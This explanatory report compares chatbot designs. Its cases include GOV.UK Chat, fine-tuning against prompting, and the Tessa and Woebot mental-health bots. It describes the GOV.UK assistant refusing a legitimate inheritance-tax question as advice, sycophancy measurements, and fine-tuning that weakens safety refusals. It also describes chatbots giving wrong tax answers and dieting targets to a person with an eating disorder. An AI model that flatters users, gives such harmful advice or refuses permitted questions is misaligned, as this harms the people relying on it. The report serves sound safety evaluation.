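GDS made the assistant available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports the same level of performance as the recent pilot but gives no new scores. If nearly all the questions were in scope, the pilot's rates imply about 1,300 flawed answers in those seven weeks. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users at the launch,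 so the number of flawed answers has probably grown since.

Independent testers soon found errors. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on tax problems of people with low incomes, tried a range of common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

- The assistant correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest was below the £10,000 at which savings income requires registration for a tax return, and it noted that other factors might still require one.
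- It wrongly stated that someone who gave a house to a sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due.
- It told a person with a pension of £33,000 that "No", they need not give back their winter fuel payment. This is true only if their total taxable income stays within £35,000. The answer went on to suggest checking the threshold, but a reader might stop at the first line.

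LITRG found accuracy below 90%, though on a much smaller sample that covered only tax. A check on tone and prohibited content can easily miss a mistake like the house answer. The pharmacy could add a rule for each dangerous mistake it finds, but GDS rejects fixes aimed at particular questions because its assistant covers so many subjects. GDS has to improve the search or the general instructions instead. The assistant's sources also exclude the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

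The Times found another omission at the launch, according to Public Sector Network. The newspaper asked what would happen to a person's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The assistant reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. An income of exactly £100,000 is within the limit, but the reply didn't mention that anything above it is not. The assistant also didn't ask about other income, which counts towards the limit. The question was clearly worded, so a system that asks for clarification only when the wording is ambiguous would not have helped.

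A writer for the consumer organisation Which? tested the assistant by asking how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On the third attempt, she was told instead that the response did not meet the content guidelines, possibly because it was unclear or misleading, or amounted to professional advice. Presumably the question had passed the routing step this time, and the output check had then flagged the answer.

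The message invited her to rephrase the question, but the new version failed too. In 2024, GDS had chosen to show one general message rather than name the rule an answer had broken, so it is hard for users to know what to change. Whether the rejection was a false positive depends on how strictly GDS defines advice. An answer that listed published exemptions without recommending any would arguably have been acceptable.

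The assistant relies on its users to catch the errors that remain. Under "Human review", DSIT mentions only the user, who can follow the links to verify the answer. GDS also monitors live conversations and sends possible problems to staff, but a user may have acted on an answer before staff see it. The team reports that people appreciated the links but doesn't say how many followed them.

Users who don't check the assistant's answers bear much of the risk. Which? warns that taxpayers who act on a wrong answer must still pay what they owe, and possibly a penalty. Incorrect advice from HMRC may bind it only in narrow circumstances, and the app's repeated warnings make it harder to argue that relying on the assistant was reasonable. In *Moffatt*, by contrast, the Canadian tribunal held that a customer did not have to check an airline's chatbot against another page of its website.

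In August 2026, GDS still called the assistant experimental. New users see three screens that explain its purpose, warn that AI makes mistakes and describe how GDS uses their data. Some users told the team it felt more capable than they expected from a government chatbot, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS wants to avoid overstating the assistant's abilities, and is working first on helping people with little AI experience ask their first question.

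The assistant can't yet pass a conversation to an employee, although GDS plans to connect users with departments' support staff in the longer term. As of March, GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the assistant on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. It has also begun experimenting with AI agents that complete tasks for users, starting with a pilot on career choices for people aged 16 to 24.

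## Prompting compared with fine-tuning

GDS rejected fine-tuning for GOV.UK Chat without measuring how well it would have worked. Other researchers have compared fine-tuning with prompting, mostly on older models. Their results depend on what the operator wants to change and who does the training.

### What training changes

Unlike a system prompt, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model can behave differently even when nothing in the input mentions the new behaviour. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, the operator collects conversations with good replies, and the training program calculates a loss for each reply:

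```
loss = − (sum of log P(token | all the text before it))
```

The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to more examples. Suppose a pharmacist's answer to the paracetamol question begins with "Don't", and the model gives that word a probability of 20%. The word adds 1.61 to the loss, but only 0.11 if training raises its probability to 90%. As with a prompt rule, the probability of "Yes" falls but never reaches zero.

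Operators often train only a small addition to the model. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, two thin matrices of width 64 contain a sixteenth as many numbers to train.

Training by a developer is a much bigger job than fine-tuning by an operator. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward its models for responding appropriately to people in distress. It defines "appropriate" using people's recorded preferences and its own ideas about the model's character, with advice from in-house experts. An operator starts with the finished model and usually has a narrow set of examples. The pharmacy's conversations could teach a model how its pharmacists talk, but very few would involve a suicidal customer.

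Even an operator who only writes prompts relies on the developer's training, which affects how well prompts work by teaching the model to put the operator's instructions before the user's.

### Correcting a mistake after launch

| Correction | What it takes | Which replies it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt rule | A sentence and a rerun of the tests | Any reply, because the model reads the rule every time |
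| New example for the software to retrieve | One good reply to a similar question | Mainly replies to similar questions |
| Fine-tuning by the operator | New examples, a training run and a rerun of the tests | Any reply, including those on subjects missing from the examples |
| Training by the developer | A new model, on the developer's schedule | Any reply, including how the model follows existing prompt rules |

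If a manufacturer adds paracetamol to a powder, the pharmacy can correct its table of ingredients in a minute. If the pharmacy had trained the old ingredients into the model, it would have to write new conversations, retrain the model and check that the old answer was gone however a customer phrased the question. GDS relied on retrieval for a similar reason.

A prompt adds computation to every conversation, though, because the model has to process it each time. A behaviour the pharmacy trains into the model takes up no space in the prompt.

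Even model developers use prompts for problems they would rather solve by training. Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5's prompts to correct several faults in its conversations about self-harm. The updates worked less well against replies that treated self-harm as an effective way to cope than against the other faults, and Anthropic said it would consider fixing this through training. Three months later, Fable 5.1 still needed a prompt rule against such replies.

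The same thing happened with questions about illegal drugs. In June, Anthropic added a prompt rule against giving doses and said that training the distinction into future models was a priority. In September, Anthropic found that, without a prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to harmful requests almost two percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5, mostly because of drug questions. The prompt again largely corrected this. An operator that reports a fault to the developer should therefore keep its own prompt rule until it has tested the new model.

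### Training a tone of voice

Fine-tuning on very few examples can beat prompting when the aim is a consistent style. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted answers that would sound natural when a voice assistant read them aloud. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write 10,000 questions with simply worded answers, based on Wikipedia articles, and kept 1,000 for testing. A reply counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 for Flesch reading ease, a formula that gives higher scores to text with shorter sentences and words.

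| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on 100 examples | Fine-tuned on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 23.2% to 95.1%, depending on settings | 46.1% to 97.9%, depending on settings |

Marquardt and Brule report that 100 examples brought most configurations above 90%, but in their detailed results for the Llama model, only 3 of the 18 combinations of training settings passed 90%, and the worst had almost no effect. An operator who trains such a model therefore has to try several settings and compare the results. The training itself takes little hardware, since they needed only one graphics processor for Llama.

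Both researchers work for Restack, which sponsored the study and sells software for deploying custom models. The comparison was also rather unfavourable to prompting. The only prompt they report for the models that weren't fine-tuned contained no examples of the style they wanted. It asked for a Flesch score above 60, which a model can't easily calculate as it writes.

The method for creating the training data also suggests an alternative to fine-tuning. When Gemini's answer scored below 75, the software prompted it to simplify the answer, up to three times, and discarded the answer if it still scored too low. An operator could do the same with live replies, since an ordinary program can calculate the score. Customers would wait longer, but the model would need no training. The study compared fine-tuning only with a prompt that had no output check.

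Tone is also a poor guide to safety. By the Flesch formula, the dangerous reply "Yes, that's fine, just follow the packet" scores about 91. The pharmacy assistant's corrected reply, which tells the customer not to take both medicines, scores about 65 because "paracetamol" and "pharmacists" are long words. Marquardt and Brule used an automatic similarity score to check that the fine-tuned models' answers stayed close in meaning to the expected ones, but such a score can easily miss a wrong number or a missing "not".

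### Training for conversations about self-harm

Anthropic has published better evidence that a developer's training can improve safety. It tested three models without a system prompt in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.5 in 86%. The improvement must come from the models themselves, but safety training may not explain all of it, because newer models are also more capable in general. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to the newer models being better at acknowledging a person's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

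Single-message tests would have missed most of this improvement. Opus 4.1 already responded appropriately to 97.2% of messages that showed a clear risk, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6%.

Later models did not continue the rise. In the table below, the figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's June 2026 report, and those for Fable 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's September report:

| Claude model | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
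|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% ± 9 | 82% ± 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% ± 10 | 85% ± 7 |
| Fable 5 | 58% ± 14 | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |

Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the 86% for Opus 4.5 isn't comparable with these scores. The June report allows a fair comparison because it gives results for several models on the same test. Without a prompt, Fable 5 scored 16 points lower than Sonnet 4.6. The combined margin of error is about 17 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and judged Fable 5 slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 in this area. Evidently, a newer model that is better at most things may not improve in this area.

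Sonnet 4.6 scored highest without the prompt and lowest with it, while Fable 5 did the opposite. One likely reason is that Anthropic revised the prompt to compensate for the particular faults that training had left in Fable 5.

Training that improves one quality can also weaken another. Anthropic tested its models for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by having them continue real conversations between users and older models. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this sometimes felt excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't limit the test to conversations that had gone wrong, so the low scores look worse than they are.

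The pharmacy might prefer Haiku's firmness with a customer who insists that the dose limit on the packet doesn't apply to him. It can't undo Anthropic's choice in Opus 4.5, but it can add a rule about dose limits to the prompt and test whether the model follows it.

### Examples of safe replies in the prompt

An operator can also show a model good replies without training it on them. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, tested this on models that readily produced offensive text. For each new message, their software searched about 42,000 conversations for the ten most similar ones in which someone had responded well to an offensive remark. It added these to the prompt before the model replied.

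The researchers compared this with two methods that required training, ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies and Director. Director trains a model to recognise toxic text and lowers the probability of toxic tokens as the model writes. They tested every method with OPT-6.7B on about 1,000 messages written to provoke unsafe replies. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of replies for qualities such as helpfulness and relevance.

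| Method | Replies that a classifier rated safe | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B alone | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 41.9% |
| Director | 79.8% | 43.0% |
| Retrieved examples | 77.6% | 69.1% |

Prompting with retrieved examples was about as safe as the trained methods by this measure, and it produced more useful replies. The trained models tended to give safe but dull answers, such as "Your opinion is quite wrong."

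The trained methods scored higher on a different classifier, Perspective API, which rated 94.5% of the fine-tuned model's replies and 97.5% of Director's as safe, compared with 89.3% for retrieved examples. Perspective scores each reply without the rest of the conversation, and Meade and colleagues suspect that it wrongly flagged replies that argued against an offensive remark. That is plausible, but they didn't verify it. In a separate comparison, human judges considered 150 pairs of replies from a larger OPT model with retrieved examples and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot whose developers had trained it on safe replies. They found the OPT model's reply more considerate in 62% of cases and BlenderBot 3's in 11%.

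The size of these gains is now mainly of historical interest, because OPT's lack of instruction tuning left a lot for the examples to correct and the conversations had at most two exchanges. Meade and colleagues' argument for prompting still applies. If an operator discovers a new kind of bad reply after launch, fine-tuning the model to correct it takes more data and another training run, whereas a new example in the prompt can take effect with the next message.

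A pharmacist could write a model answer about a new powder on the day it goes on sale. The weak point is the search for a relevant example. Even randomly chosen examples made OPT less toxic, since they all demonstrated the same attitude, but an example about the wrong medicine won't help a customer who needs a particular warning.

### Specialised models for completing tasks

The comparison that Cao cited in the DiagGPT paper tested whether a system could complete a task such as booking a hotel. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, used MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 dialogues with a database to search. At each turn, the model had to identify the subject and update the slots, such as the price range or the day. A program then searched the database, and the model wrote a reply. ChatGPT was the best of the five general-purpose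 models they tested:

| System | Turns with every slot correct | Dialogues that reached the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised models | 60% | 82% |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 13% | 31% |
| ChatGPT with instructions and examples | 27% | 44% |
| The same, with the correct slot values supplied | Not applicable | 68% |

The last row shows that many of ChatGPT's failures came from losing track of what the user had asked for. Errors also persist, because the software only adds each turn's changes to the existing record. If the pharmacy's assistant fails to record that a customer is taking paracetamol, every later answer will be based on an incomplete list unless she mentions it again.

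Hudeček and Dušek deliberately didn't tune the prompts for each model, and their software chose from only ten stored examples per subject. The specialised models had trained on the full set. The results therefore show what a 2023 model could do with little preparation, not the best that prompting could achieve.

By 2025, general-purpose models had caught up on this kind of task. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) lists a task success rate of 88.0% for a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.0 and 87.1% for the best fine-tuned specialised model. The specialised model still has the higher combined score, 105.1 to 101.3, but the formula explains why:

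```
combined = BLEU + (inform + success) / 2
```

"Inform" measures whether the system offered something suitable, and the Claude system scored higher on this too. The specialised model led only on BLEU, by 16.5 to 9.5, which measures how closely the wording matches a reply written by a person. A customer is served just as well by the right warning in different words. The choice of model mattered far more, since versions of the same system built on two models with about 7 billion parameters succeeded only about 61% of the time.

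The distinction between specialised models and LLMs has also become less useful, because researchers now fine-tune LLMs. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) reports that Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned directly on MultiWOZ, beat earlier models that had extra training on dialogues. The pharmacy could fine-tune an LLM to record medicines accurately and still use a prompt for its rules.

### How fine-tuning can weaken safety

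An operator's fine-tuning can undo part of the developer's safety training even if every training example is harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on school maths problems, with and without a safety prompt from the model's developer, Meta, which gave a general instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. They tested the model on 400 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only replies that scored 5 counted as harmful.

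| Safety prompt during training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful replies | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and deployment gave the worst result for safety, even though the model then works under familiar conditions. Leaving the prompt out of training and adding it afterwards cut harmful replies from 18.08% to 1.08%, but lowered the maths score by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues call this approach "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

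Exactly why this works is unknown. One plausible explanation is that a model trained with the safety prompt sees it thousands of times in examples that comply with the user and never refuse, so the prompt gradually loses its connection with refusing. Switching to a different safety prompt after training didn't solve the problem.

The same method worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model gave harmful replies to 27.0% of the requests when Lyu and colleagues used the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, and to 4.5% when they used it only in testing. Its maths score was almost the same either way.

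The results for medical conversations are closer to the pharmacy's case and less alarming. With the safety prompt, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 1.05% of requests before it was fine-tuned on these conversations. After fine-tuning, the rate was 3.75% if training had included the prompt and 1.50% if it hadn't. The requests came from categories where fine-tuning tends to do the most damage, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect on ordinary traffic.

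Adding refusals to the training data also helped, but mainly with requests like those in the added examples. The researchers mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses. When they used the safety prompt both during and after training, harmful replies to direct requests fell to 2.5%, but the rate was 12% on 100 harmful requests written in the style of maths problems. The rate on those 100 requests was 5% when they trained without the prompt or the added refusals and used the prompt afterwards.

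If the pharmacy fine-tunes a model, it should therefore try leaving the safety rules out of the training conversations and adding them to the prompt when the model is deployed. This may not work for its whole scenario prompt, because Lyu and colleagues tested short, general safety prompts, not working instructions about refunds or telephone numbers. All the models tested are also several generations old. After training, the pharmacy would have to repeat its safety tests, including tests on subjects unrelated to medicines, and compare the results with the original model's.

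### Therabot's supervision

Therabot, a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College, was carefully fine-tuned, but researchers still supervised it closely. Its team began work in 2019 and consulted psychologists and psychiatrists throughout. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes its trial with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that participants' symptoms improved significantly. It also reports that they trusted the chatbot about as much as they would a therapist, and such trust makes a bad reply more dangerous.

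Therabot's team supplemented training with other safeguards. Therabot directed users who expressed suicidal thoughts to emergency services or a crisis line, according to Gadget Review's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, one of the trial's leaders, also monitored every message for problematic replies, and notes that this would be hard to do in a widely used service.

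The trial therefore tested the fine-tuned model, the crisis response and the human supervision together. Its good safety record doesn't show how the model would have done alone or whether the safeguards were necessary. Testing whether they were necessary would take a comparison group without them, which would be hard to justify ethically. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, nevertheless told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, because of the wide range of high-risk situations it might face.

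Later pilots also used human supervision. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one automatic alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call under the study's rules. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could watch the chatbot's conversations and would have been alerted to any harmful reply, but none occurred. These results suggest that supervision can be manageable for low-risk users. The first pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so a public service should expect more alerts, and more serious ones.

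Such safeguards are far from universal. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that several chatbots had no means of identifying a crisis and that some offered only fixed references to outside help. It describes review by clinicians or trained staff as the ideal. A pharmacy chain can't have someone read every message, so even a fine-tuned assistant would need automatic checks to pick out the conversations a pharmacist should see.

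## Generated replies compared with scripted dialogue

A pharmacy that can't have someone read every conversation could have a pharmacist write every reply in advance. The assistant then couldn't invent a refund or a dose, but it could still send a customer the wrong reply.

### What a script guarantees

If a rule-based assistant has 500 replies, a pharmacist can read them all before launch, but nobody can review every pairing of message and reply, because customers can type anything. The pairings matter because whether a reply does harm depends on the message it answers. For example, "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer to a question about paying by card but a dangerous one to the question about the cold powder.

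Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, recorded many such mismatches. Their chatbot, Tessa, led women at risk of an eating disorder through eight scripted conversations on subjects such as exercise, healthy eating and critical comments. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 messages, and the researchers read the transcripts to find bad replies.

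When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat." Tessa told the user to take a moment for a pat on the back. Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was awesome that she could remember feeling confident. A psychologist could easily have approved both replies beforehand, because each suits the kind of answer its writer expected.

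Tessa also raised false alarms. One user wrote that negative conversations about her body were only hurting her, and the words "hurting myself" set off a crisis module. Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation looped for ten more lines. She left and never came back. The researchers kept the module anyway because it might catch a real crisis.

The stability that Cao credited to some rule-based systems is an advantage only if someone finds and corrects the bad replies. Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, plus eight meetings, and rewrote the replies that had failed. In 26,305 messages sent after most of the changes, they found only a few minor errors. But they had no fixed definition of a bad reply, so their work doesn't give a failure rate.

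Many of the corrections made Tessa blander. The researchers replaced praise with neutral statements, and Tessa's new reply to "Don't eat" was to thank the user for thinking about the question. This no longer rewards the plan but doesn't challenge it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Each scripted reply has to suit every possible answer, so it can't be very specific.

Scripted systems need retesting after each change too. When the team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, people who typed "STOP" to leave the programme kept getting messages because the command no longer worked properly.

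An operator can avoid most misunderstandings by offering buttons instead of a text box. If the pharmacy's customers had to pick their medicines from a list, the software could identify exactly what they had picked. But a customer who knows her powder only as "that hot lemon stuff" might pick the wrong one or give up.

### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

The chatbot Tessa became well known in 2023, when it gave advice that its original authors had never written. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, had funded its development, and the company Cass ran it. That spring, NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, that she could lose one to two pounds a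 week and should eat at least 500 calories a day less than she burned. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

Some of Tessa's bad replies came from a script and others from a generative model:

| When | What Tessa did | Where the words came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Praised a user who planned not to eat | The research team's script |
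| October 2022 | Told a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit | Disputed. Cass says a script, but the original team denies writing it |
| Early 2023 | Gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines | A generative model, according to Cass, which gave no details |
| May 2023 | Gave Maxwell targets for losing weight | Almost certainly a generative model |

Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told reporters that the company had upgraded Tessa in 2022 with a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would never have approved it. Both agree that the chatbot had become able to write its own answers, which is the main reason to attribute the May advice to a model.

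*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the research version contained an AI algorithm. The "rule-based" label was inaccurate, but the algorithm only sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure to help choose replies, and it wrote none of them. The article's example of a failure also gives its argument little support. When a user listed reasons for hating herself, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. Chan and colleagues blame a standard positive reply for that exchange and list the sorting algorithm as part of the remedy.

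Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original Tessa team, said that the version they tested was designed so that it couldn't go off the rails. That was true of its wording, but only while the system stayed unchanged. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a study of a similar chatbot, reports that controlled trials had shown that Tessa worked. But trials of a scripted chatbot do not test replies that a model writes later. An operator that rents a scripted system therefore needs a contract that forbids the supplier from adding generated replies without the operator's approval.

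A general output filter would probably have allowed the advice given in May, because a calorie target is ordinary in most conversations about diet. The pharmacy's assistant could make the same kind of mistake if a customer with an eating disorder asked about slimming products.

### One script, four chatbots

Tessa's two versions covered different questions, so comparing them can't show whether generated replies are better or worse than scripted ones. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compares the two more directly. Fifteen psychology researchers wrote 1,876 lines of dialogue to encourage people to exercise. Much of it used motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks questions and reflects the answers back so that people find their own reasons to change. The lines formed a tree, and the user's answer determined which line came next.

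In the first study, 43 people each talked to four chatbots:

- The rule-based one followed the tree and never departed from its wording.
- The unguided one was GPT-4o with a short prompt that named the method and the topic.
- The fine-tuned one was GPT-4o after further training on the script.
- The prompted one was GPT-4o with the script in its prompt. Before each reply, it received the conversation so far and the branches that the script allowed next.

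After each conversation, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Software also counted how many of the experts' questions each chatbot had asked.

| Chatbot | Experts' questions asked | Perceived adherence to the method | Empathy | Motivation to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 3.13 | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| Unguided LLM | 12.6% | 3.13 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
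| Fine-tuned LLM | 70.2% | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Prompted LLM | 96.4% | 3.74 | 3.07 | 3.42 |

The prompted chatbot asked nearly as many of the experts' questions as the rule-based one, and participants rated it higher on all three qualities in the table. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also found its language better and its conversation more engaging. Sun and colleagues summarise this as a success for script-aligned LLMs in general, but the fine-tuned chatbot clearly beat the rule-based one only on empathy, and the unguided chatbot also beat the rule-based one on empathy.

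The prompted chatbot also scored higher than the fine-tuned one on perceived adherence, 3.74 to 3.31, and brought 98% of its topics to a natural end, compared with 71%. Its task was easier because it could read the next step of the script, while the fine-tuned model had to reproduce the sequence from training. Fine-tuning did better than prompting at producing a consistent tone of voice, but that is a different task from keeping to a long sequence of questions.

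The ratings are a poor guide to what the chatbots did. The unguided LLM asked roughly one in eight of the experts' questions and the rule-based chatbot asked nearly all of them, yet participants rated both 3.13 for adherence. The unguided model may have asked good questions of its own, which the count leaves out. Still, an operator can't use such ratings to check whether a system covers the necessary steps, because pharmacy customers, for example, might be very happy with an assistant that never asks what other medicines they take.

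### Using less of the script

The second study by Sun and colleagues tested whether experts need to write the whole script. For each reply, one LLM chose whether to ask a question, give advice or reflect what the user had said, and a second LLM wrote the reply. The second LLM had to paraphrase the experts' questions and advice but could word reflections freely, because the researchers considered these less risky. This design used 704 of the script's 1,876 lines, or 37.5%.

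Twenty-one people used the chatbots on their phones for ten days. Each person used the rule-based chatbot for five days and an LLM chatbot for the other five. One group's LLM chatbot used the full script, and the other group's used the reduced one.

The two LLM chatbots got similar ratings. For perceived adherence, the full-script version scored 3.83 and the reduced-script version 3.90. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, but with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Compared with the rule-based chatbot, the full-script version was significantly better on five of seven measures, but the reduced-script version was significantly better on only two.

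The first step of the reduced design was not very accurate either. Sun and colleagues tested several models on existing counselling transcripts, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o picked the labelled strategy 63.6% of the time on one set and 47.2% on a harder one. They consider this acceptable because more than one strategy can suit the same moment. That argument is reasonable for a chat about walking more, but a pharmacy assistant that gives advice when it should have asked a question may recommend the wrong medicine.

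Neither study measured how often a chatbot gave a harmful reply. The ratings might even have gone up if a chatbot had warmly encouraged someone with a heart condition to start running. Sun and colleagues warn that LLMs can produce inappropriate replies even when they follow expert scripts, and recommend monitoring and fallbacks for risky situations. Sun and colleagues also didn't measure how much time the reduced script saved the experts.

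### A trial that counted safety events

In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) looked for harm. They randomly assigned 160 adults to use a generative or a rule-based version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, for two weeks in late 2023. All the authors worked for Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot.

| | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
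| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| Users' problems described correctly | 98% | 69% |
| Satisfaction (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Participants whose messages set off the crisis classifier | 25% | 17% |

The versions differed most in how accurately they identified users' problems. Each version described the user's problem and asked whether the description was right. The rule-based version was wrong nearly a third of the time, even though experts could have reviewed every sentence it sent.

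The safety result is reassuring but weak. With no serious events among 81 people, the true rate over two weeks could still be almost 4%. The trial also excluded people who had a suicide plan or had recently attempted suicide. The difference in crisis alerts could be due to chance, and it reflects what users wrote rather than how well the chatbot answered.

The trial also couldn't compare how a script and a model respond to a crisis, because both versions responded in the same way. A classifier screened every message users typed. If a message suggested an intention to harm themselves or others, the software offered a list of helplines instead of passing the message to the LLM. The generative version had further safeguards, including an off-topic filter, rules in every prompt, Microsoft's content filter and a list of banned words.

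After the trial, the researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. If the replies were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The researchers worked for the company and checked the replies only against its own rules.

Those rules allowed a reply that the researchers noted as undesirable. When a user wrote only that they were feeling hungover, Woebot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which would be a bad thing to tell someone with a drinking problem. The model, text-davinci-003, is several generations old, and a current one might well do better, but an operator would still need a rule against such replies before a review could count them as failures.

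### What other comparisons add

Expert assessment can reveal differences that users' ratings miss. Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, had 18 adults play the part of an inactive person in three coaching sessions. One coach was Aimi, an LLM system, one was a person with basic training, and one was a rule-based chatbot with buttons for answers. An expert then coded the transcripts. The table gives the median for each coach:

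| Measure | Aimi | Human coach | Rule-based chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Reflections that added meaning | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Participants' remarks that favoured change | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Expert's overall rating (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Aimi used the method more fully than the rule-based chatbot, but participants' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly. Several people complained that Aimi kept repeating what they had said. One asked for a suggestion and got it as another question. The expert counted more reflection as better, so some of the behaviour that annoyed people raised Aimi's score.

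The figures for remarks in favour of change also warrant caution. Participants could answer the rule-based chatbot only by choosing from its buttons, so its designers had written any such remarks in those conversations. The participants were also acting, and only one expert coded the transcripts.

Reviews that pool many trials don't consistently favor either generated or scripted replies for reducing symptoms. According to *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, generative chatbots reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations relative to control groups, and retrieval-based ones, which select from stored replies, reduced it by 0.25. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, found a reliable benefit for rule-based and retrieval-based chatbots but not for generative ones, whose results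 varied too widely. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* found a modest benefit for rule-based chatbots and too few LLM studies to judge LLM-based ones.

These comparisons are also weaker than they appear because reviewers disagree about how to classify the chatbots. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* found that one review classed Woebot as retrieval-based and another as AI-driven. The pooled trials also differed in their participants and control groups, so a difference in results between two types of chatbot could have other causes. A reduction in average symptoms also doesn't rule out serious harm to a few users.

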